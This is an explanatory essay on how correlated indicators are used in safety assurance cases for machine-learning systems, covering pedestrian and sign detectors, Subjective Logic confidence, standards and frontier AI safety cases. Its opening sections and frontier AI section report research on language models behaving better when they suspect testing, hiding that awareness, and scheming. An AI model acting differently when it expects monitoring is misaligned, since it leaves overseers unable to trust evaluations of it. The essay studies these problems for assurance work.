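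The results of later experiments also vary. *Value Leakage* (2026) added a note to each prompt saying that the prompt was part of an evaluation, which greatly reduced the measured bias in almost all the models tested. However, an explicit note may affect a model differently from its own suspicion that it is being tested. Ivanov, in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, quotes an Anthropic report in which suppressing one internal representation of testing moderately increased a Claude model's misbehaviour, while random changes had much smaller effects. But in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), suppressing two models' awareness of testing did not increase their measured tendency towards self-preservation.

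Differences in test awareness can also distort comparisons between models. Suppose two chatbots each give a harmful answer 0.2% of the time when they think they are in a test and 2% of the time otherwise. If one recognises 90% of tests and the other 30%, their measured failure rates will be 0.38% and 1.46%. But if each mistakes 5% of real conversations for tests, both will fail in about 1.9% of real conversations.

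*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) found a strong rank correlation (−0.77) between awareness and safety measures across open models, after adjusting for model size. Size is therefore an unlikely explanation, but a comparison across models can't show how awareness changes any one model's behaviour.

Models can mention being tested less often while getting better at recognising tests, so counting these mentions can mislead. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites UK AI Security Institute results for two successive Claude models. From Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, unprompted remarks about testing fell from 11.0% to 2.3%, but the share of tests the models identified when the institute asked them afterwards rose from 12.5% to 45.5%. The second measure is also imperfect, because a model may recognise a test only once someone asks.

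Montoya, Haskins and Adams, in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, trained models to show a harmless coding habit more often in tests than in ordinary use. When they removed every detected mention of testing from the models' reasoning, a gap of 7 percentage points remained in one model and 65 points in a smaller one. Because the models were trained to behave this way, the figures don't measure how common such gaps are, but they show that excluding the runs in which a model mentions the test doesn't rule out an effect of test awareness. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (2026) used this kind of exclusion and found that its main result survived, but still warned of selection effects and errors by the judge.

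Altering activations gives stronger evidence, but it requires access to the model's internals and may change more than awareness. More realistic tests also help. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to give an alignment assessment of a leading model because the model's outputs mentioned being tested so often that the results would not be reliable.

### How far the remedies go

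Defenders of indicators can reply that engineers can avoid most of the problems above if they understand why an indicator is linked to failures, check the link repeatedly, and keep the indicator out of training.

Causal knowledge helps most when the mechanism is simple and engineers can test it directly. For example, they can test the effect of occlusion by moving a parked van in a simulator. A plausible explanation without such a test is much weaker protection against a misleading correlation. The researchers who linked complicated code to faults had a plausible explanation, as did the doctors who expected drugs that suppressed extra heartbeats to save lives.

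Repeated validation can reveal correlations that arose by chance or that no longer hold in new settings. This was easy in the conformal prediction audit because the models often gave wrong answers and the questions already had labels. It is harder for rare safety failures, because detecting a doubling of the failure rate takes about 70 failures, and a team that updates its detector every month may not see that many between updates.

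Keeping an indicator out of training prevents the most direct form of Goodhart's law, but the developer still uses the indicator to choose what to release. If a developer picks the highest-scoring of 20 similar versions, its score will be about 1.9 standard deviations above their average through selection alone. If the correlation between score and safety among those versions is 0.5, its safety will be only about 0.9 standard deviations above average. The indicator also becomes less separate from training over time because, as OpenAI points out, developers turn misbehaviour they catch in use into new tests and then improve their models against those tests.

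Evaluation awareness leaves the gap that is hardest to close. Comparing test results with failures in real use can reveal that a model behaves better in tests, but only if someone observes those failures. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) warns that good behaviour under one form of oversight may not carry over to another. A model that behaves well whenever it expects monitoring could do well in both tests and monitored use. The two sets of results would agree perfectly but give no evidence of how the model behaves when it doesn't expect monitoring.

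## How should a correlation be used in an assurance case?

Engineers who rely on a correlation should state it as a separate claim with its own evidence, scope and conditions for withdrawing it. Otherwise it stays implicit in the step from a test result to a safety claim, where a reviewer can easily overlook it.

*Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* describes a method that makes such steps visible. Engineers write a safety argument, which connects claims to evidence, and a separate confidence argument, which explains why anyone should trust those connections. The two meet at assurance claim points, which mark three kinds of assertion:

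- **Asserted context:** the description of the operating domain and other background is valid.
- **Asserted solution:** the evidence itself is sound. For example, the test images have correct labels.
- **Asserted inference:** the evidence, if sound, supports the claim.

A link between an indicator and safety failures is an asserted inference. The confidence argument has to give grounds for believing it, identify the remaining doubts (assurance deficits), and show that they are too small to cause concern.

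### An argument with one indicator

Suppose a team wants to release an update to its pedestrian detector without repeating the full count of misses. The previous version missed 0.3% of pedestrians in a large labelled sample, and the acceptance criterion allows 0.5%. The indicator is the share of detections that survive added noise. With invented figures, the argument might look like this:

| Part | Content | What would defeat it |
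|---|---|---|
| Safety claim | The updated detector misses at most 0.5% of pedestrians within 25 metres on city streets | A count of misses above that rate |
| Measured result | The noise score rose from 90% to 92% | A faulty test, or test images that were also in the training data |
| Link | If an update doesn't lower the noise score, misses rise by no more than half | Updates that keep the score up but raise misses by more |
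| Evidence for the link | The team predicted this for 40 earlier updates and was right each time | Labelling errors that affect both measurements |
| Scope | Same camera, network design and cities, and no training on the noise score | A change in any of these |

By the zero-failure bound, 40 correct predictions out of 40 are compatible with the link failing for up to about 7% of updates. A more serious problem is that if updates rarely do any harm, a useless score would have the same perfect record. The team therefore also needs to know what the score does when an update makes the detector worse.

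Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, split the use of evidence into two steps. A *measured* claim states what the test found, and a *useful* claim states what the result means for safety. A sideclaim gives the conditions under which the second follows from the first. Here, the useful claim is that misses have risen by no more than half, and the scope is the sideclaim. To judge how well a result separates true claims from false ones, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest measures such as

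$$\log\frac{P(E\mid C)}{P(E\mid \text{not } C)}$$

where E is the measured claim and C the useful one. Suppose 90% of harmless updates keep the noise score up, but so do 60% of harmful ones. The ratio inside the logarithm is then only 1.5. If 80% of updates are harmless to begin with, passing the noise test raises the probability that this one is harmless to 86%. Most of that confidence comes from the team's good record with updates and very little from the indicator. Multiplying by the confidence in the sideclaim, say 95%, leaves about 81% for the useful claim.

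### Subjective Logic

A percentage like 86% doesn't show how much data lies behind it. Subjective Logic, the calculus that CUBICS uses, keeps track of this by dividing an opinion about a claim into belief *b*, disbelief *d* and uncertainty *u*, which add up to 1. After *r* successes and *s* failures, the usual formulas are

$$b=\frac{r}{r+s+2},\qquad d=\frac{s}{r+s+2},\qquad u=\frac{2}{r+s+2}$$

A detector that finds 8 of 10 people gets a belief of 0.67 and an uncertainty of 0.17, while one that finds 800 of 1,000 gets a belief of 0.80 and an uncertainty of 0.002.

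Each opinion corresponds to a Beta distribution, a curve that shows how plausible each possible success rate is. Under the usual starting assumption, the distribution's two parameters are r + 1 and s + 1. For 8 successes out of 10, the 95% interval is wide, from 48% to 94%. For 800 out of 1,000, it narrows to between 77% and 82%.

Trust discounting adjusts an opinion that comes from a source we don't fully trust. If *t* is our belief that the source is trustworthy, the adjusted opinion is

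$$b'=t\,b,\qquad d'=t\,d,\qquad u'=1-t(b+d)$$

Lower trust therefore turns both belief and disbelief into uncertainty.

### From 98% to 95%

*Can you trust your ML metrics?* (Herd and Burton, 2024) applies this to a network that recognises German traffic signs. In its example, a car that drives itself on the motorway must hand control back to the driver when it detects a construction sign. The network recognised 470 of 480 such signs, a recall of 98%.

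They first turned the count into an opinion, with a belief of 0.975, a disbelief of 0.021 and an uncertainty of 0.004. Then they measured the network's calibration with the Brier score. The score was 0.004, which is very good, and they converted it into a belief of 0.995 that the network is well calibrated. Discounting the recall by this belief raised the uncertainty to about 0.009. A cautious engineer would use the lower end of the interval at each stage:

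| | Lower end, 95% interval | Lower end, 99% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Recall, allowing for sample size | 96.2% | 95.6% |
| Recall, also discounted for calibration | 95.0% | 94.0% |

Fraunhofer IKS's *Metrics as an indicator of AI safety* gives the results as 96% and approximately 95%, while Herd and Burton's paper gives 95.6% and 94%. That paper labels its intervals as 95%, but recalculating them shows that they are 99% intervals, which explains the difference.

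Even with a trust of 0.995, the discounted opinion is as uncertain as one from a test with only 217 signs. At that trust, no number of test images could bring the uncertainty below 0.005, the uncertainty of a test with about 400 signs. Herd and Burton also tried discounting for coverage, the share of listed combinations of conditions that the test images include. The lower end of their interval fell to 91% with a hypothetical coverage of 99%, and to 70% with a coverage of 90%.

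The reduction to 96% follows from the number of signs, assuming they are a representative sample. The further reduction to 95% is harder to justify. Herd and Burton argue that poor calibration can cause misclassifications and so bias the recall. But recall is measured by checking the network's output against each sign's label, so it already includes any such misclassifications. Calibration might still predict how well the recall holds up on new roads, but that link would need evidence that poorly calibrated networks lose more recall in new conditions. The calculation instead uses the calibration score as the strength of the link. Herd and Burton acknowledge that empirical work still has to show how well their distributions capture the actual statistical uncertainty.

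Herd, Zacchi and Burton (2024), in *A deductive approach to safety assurance*, build a short assurance argument around the same recall figure. It has a *sufficiency* claim, that the network recognises construction signs while the camera works within its specified range, and a *resilience* claim, that the system notices when this assumption fails and switches the function off. With A for the assumption and G for the guarantee, the underlying formula is

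$$P(G)=P(A)\,P(G\mid A)+P(\text{not }A)\,P(G\mid \text{not }A)$$

If the assumption holds 97% of the time, the recall is 98% when it holds, and the system copes with 60% of the cases where it fails, the total is 96.9%. An engineer who relies on a correlation can separate these two kinds of case in the same way and ask what protects people when the correlation fails.

### What the standards ask

ISO 21448, an international standard for road vehicles, covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, such as when a working detector can't recognise people in fog. According to *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, developers must define an acceptance criterion for each safety goal and refine it for subsystems such as perception. The criterion can be a number, such as an acceptable accident rate. Developers must also find as many unknown dangerous conditions as possible.

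ISO/PAS 8800, which covers artificial intelligence in road vehicles, builds on this approach. To apply it to metrics, the developer breaks each guarantee down into measurable properties and derives a target for each property from the acceptance criterion. The developer must then argue that these properties together are enough, which is Burton's inductive step. In 2023, Burton and Herd wrote that the industry had not agreed which methods were sufficient for this.

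UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, also covers safety performance indicators, which developers monitor after release. As Herd, Heinemann and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, each indicator compares a measurement with a threshold and belongs to a particular claim in the assurance case. If the measurement violates the threshold, the claim no longer holds as stated.

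*Lagging* indicators count outcomes such as accidents and system failures. *Leading* indicators, such as the number of low-confidence classifications, are meant to give earlier warning. Accidents matter in themselves, but low-confidence classifications are useful as a warning only if they tend to accompany or precede failures.

### Updating confidence during operation

Herd, Heinemann and colleagues use leading indicators to update the confidence in a claim while a system is running. In their simulation, a car has to detect traffic cones around roadworks. Before release, the detector found 2,334 of 2,440 cones, or 95.66%. During a drive, a monitor examines ten images at a time and records a violation for each image in which the detector misses at least half of the cones within range. It turns the ten results into an opinion $\omega_I$ that the indicator is satisfied, and updates the opinion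 ω about the claim:

$$\omega'=\neg\,\omega_I\boxtimes(\omega\oplus\omega_I)$$

The operation ⊕ pools the old and new evidence, which reduces uncertainty. The operation ⊠ then moves belief in the claim to disbelief, in proportion to the belief that the indicator was violated.

Suppose three of the ten images are violations. Adding seven successes and three failures to the original counts would lower the success rate only from 95.66% to 95.55%. Under the rule Herd, Heinemann and colleagues propose, belief instead drops at once and recovers slowly if no more violations follow. They deliberately depart from ordinary Bayesian updating to get a prompt reaction to danger. This makes sense for an alarm, but it means that nobody should read the resulting belief as an estimate of the detector's success rate.

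A monitor can identify missed cones in the simulator, where every cone's position is known. In a real car, it would have to use a substitute, such as disagreement between camera and radar, and the developer would need evidence linking that disagreement to misses. Without such evidence, the rule can create false confidence, because an indicator unrelated to misses might never be violated, and every period without a violation would increase belief in the detector.

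The rule also assumes that successive groups of ten images are independent. At 20 images a second, each group covers only half a second, so the next group usually shows the same cones and the two are correlated. Herd, Heinemann and colleagues plan to model this correlation in future work.

### Objections to numerical confidence

In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2016), NASA researchers Graydon and Holloway reviewed 12 methods for calculating confidence in assurance arguments. They found examples in which nine of the methods gave implausible results. For the other three, they had no suitable worked example to modify.

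In one example, a system has 21 hazards. With good evidence for all of them, the calculated support for the safety claim was 0.80. Making the evidence for one hazard almost worthless lowered the support only to 0.77. Then relabelling 19 of the well-controlled hazards as a single hazard, without changing the system or what anyone knew about it, lowered the support to 0.08. With another method, reducing confidence in the completeness of the hazard analysis from 99.9% to 0.1% lowered confidence in the system's safety only from 90% to 86%.

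Herd and Burton's method came later than the nine methods, but one of the nine also used belief, disbelief and uncertainty with Beta distributions. When indicators are combined, good scores for noise and calibration could outweigh a very poor result for partly hidden pedestrians.

Graydon and Holloway also found no trustworthy source for the numbers that assessors must supply. They suggest checking whether different assessors reach similar results, and whether systems with higher calculated confidence have fewer accidents. Under the second check, calculated confidence would be another indicator that needs a demonstrated link to failures.

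Bloomfield and Rushby reply that assessors should calculate confidence only after judging the argument logically sound. They require assessors to accept every supporting claim as true first, so worthless evidence for one hazard would stop the assessment before any calculation. They consider Subjective Logic and similar methods unsuitable for whole arguments, because these methods are meant to assess soundness, counter-evidence and strength all at once.

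This reply deals well with Graydon and Holloway's extreme cases. It helps less with a link, because someone still has to decide whether a link that may fail for 7% of updates counts as true. Bloomfield and Rushby say that the probabilities in one of their own examples were "plucked from the air", and that the relationships among such numbers matter more than their values. They mainly recommend the calculation for comparing arguments and deciding where more evidence would help. This use is reasonable and doesn't require the final number to be an accurate probability of safety.

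### Evidence that shares data

Suppose two indicators support the claim that a detector is safe, and each leaves a 10% chance that the claim is false. If their errors are independent, the chance that both are wrong is 1%. But if both depend on the same wrongly labelled images, the second indicator adds nothing, and the chance that the claim is false stays at 10%.

Dependence matters much less when an argument needs two different claims to be true. With 90% confidence in each, the confidence in both together is 81% if they are independent and at least 80% however they are related. Bloomfield and Rushby get the second figure by adding the two 10% doubts. But developers usually present several indicators as extra support for one conclusion, and wrongly assuming independence is most harmful in that case.

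In the traffic-sign example, Herd and Burton also calculated recall and calibration from the same 480 images, so the ten missed signs both lower the recall and worsen the calibration score. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend modelling complicated dependencies with a Bayesian network, a diagram of how quantities influence one another, with probabilities attached. A simpler precaution is to measure the two properties on separate images with separately produced labels, though both sets could still lack the same rare conditions.

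### Guards

Bloomfield and Rushby would rather rest safety on guards than on a learned component. Guards are simpler parts that engineers can assure by conventional means and that intervene when the system approaches dangerous limits. In an example from *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems*, a sensor may use machine learning but the guards may not, because machine learning could make their behaviour impossible to verify. The guards need a higher degree of assurance than the sensor. They must detect that the system is about to leave its permitted limits, and a recovery action must then bring it back.

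Some guards can be simple, such as a photocell that detects when it is too dark for a drone to fly safely. Guarding a pedestrian detector is harder because the guard has to perceive the person the detector missed. Radar can report an obstacle without machine learning, but its value depends on how often it fails at the same time as the camera. If the detector misses 1% of people and the radar catches 99% of those, together they miss one person in 10,000, but if the radar catches only 90% of those, they miss one in 1,000.

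A simple guard, where possible, is a better foundation for an assurance case than a correlation, because it can limit the harm from failures that no indicator predicted. Correlations can still help engineers design the guard. For example, to set the photocell's threshold, they need to know how the failure rate changes with the light level.

### Safety cases for frontier AI

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) sketches a possible safety case for a highly capable general-purpose model. The safety objective is a chance of less than one in ten million per year that the model causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths. The case argues that the model isn't capable enough to cause such harm, and the evidence includes capability tests and attempts by outside experts to provoke dangerous behaviour. The paper offers this as an illustration and doesn't claim that such a case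 would be sound.

The capability scores are indicators, and the sketch doesn't connect them numerically to the figure of one in ten million. Such a connection would be extremely hard to test because the events are so rare. The sketch uses capability more convincingly to decide when the case expires. It includes a margin for further training and for a year of expected improvements in prompting and supporting software. Once the model's capabilities exceed that margin, the developer has to prepare a new case.

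One published argument that relies on an indicator concerns scheming, in which a model secretly pursues aims that its developers don't want. OpenAI and Apollo Research used a training method called deliberative alignment to reduce measured scheming from over 10% to under 1%. In a March 2026 critique from the University of York, Feakins and colleagues describe this work as an implicit argument for reduced risk, since neither company presented it as a full safety case.

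In Bloomfield and Rushby's terms, the fall in the test results is the measured claim. The useful claim would be that the model schemes less in real use. Inferring the second from the first requires a sideclaim that the improvement isn't due to the model recognising the tests. The two percentages alone can't support that sideclaim, and the evidence on evaluation awareness makes it hard to assume.

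The York critique also argues that a safety case should accompany a system from early design until its retirement. Such a case would record how developers chose an indicator, whether they trained on it, and how it compares with failures after release. Feakins and colleagues also oppose turning safety-case arguments into fixed rules, and a threshold that suits one model may be wrong for its successor.

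Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, point out that when a company builds a product on another developer's model, the developer may update that model without notice. If the company's evidence for a correlation comes from the old version, the update can take the product outside the correlation's scope before the company knows the model has changed.

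### Matching the use to the evidence

How much evidence a correlation needs depends on what happens if it is wrong. Using it to choose what to test requires the least evidence. Suppose a monitor flags 10% of scenes, and the detector fails three times as often in those as in the others. Labelling only flagged scenes then finds 2.5 times as many failures per label as random sampling. If the correlation turns out to be false, the team has wasted some labelling effort, but it hasn't declared an unsafe detector safe. The team should still label a random sample.

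A team that restricts the operating domain needs measured failure rates for its particular detector on both sides of the boundary. The invented detector misses 0.1% of people by day, 1% on dry nights and 10% on rainy nights. Keeping the car off the road on rainy nights lowers the detector's overall miss rate from 0.46% to 0.27%. If the car fails to recognise a quarter of those nights, the rate is about 0.31%. The team therefore needs evidence about the rain sensor as well as the effect of rain.

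A developer who uses an indicator to trigger reviews also relies on it when it raises no alarm, so its correlation with the failure rate has to hold as the system and its surroundings change. Suppose there is a 10% chance in any month that the failure rate has risen substantially, and that the indicator raises an alarm in 60% of such months and 10% of the others. An alarm increases the probability of a substantial rise to 40%, which easily justifies a review. The absence of an alarm only reduces it to about 5%. A developer can therefore use the indicator to schedule extra reviews, but should keep the regular ones.

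Supporting a numerical claim requires the most evidence. The link has to predict the size of a change in the failure rate as well as its direction, for new models or updates, and at failure rates close to the one claimed. Bloomfield and Rushby give a formula that shows how much the remaining doubt matters:

$$R=P_{ok}R_{ok}+(1-P_{ok})R_{\text{not ok}}$$

Here $P_{ok}$ is the probability that the argument is correct, and the other two terms on the right are the risks if it is correct and if it isn't. Suppose a link predicts a miss rate of 1 in 1,000 and the team is 95% sure of the link, but the rate would be 1 in 50 if the link were wrong. The expected miss rate is then about 1 in 500, and more than half of it comes from the 5% chance that the link is wrong.

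A team can reduce this dependence by using the link to shorten a direct test. In the earlier conservative Bayesian inference example, where the target was one failure in 10,000 trials, raising the prior confidence from 75% to 90% reduced the number of failure-free trials needed from about 20,500 to 8,300. Good evidence for a link could justify that higher prior confidence. If the link were wrong and the system failed once in 1,000 trials, it would have only a 0.02% chance of completing the shorter test without a failure.
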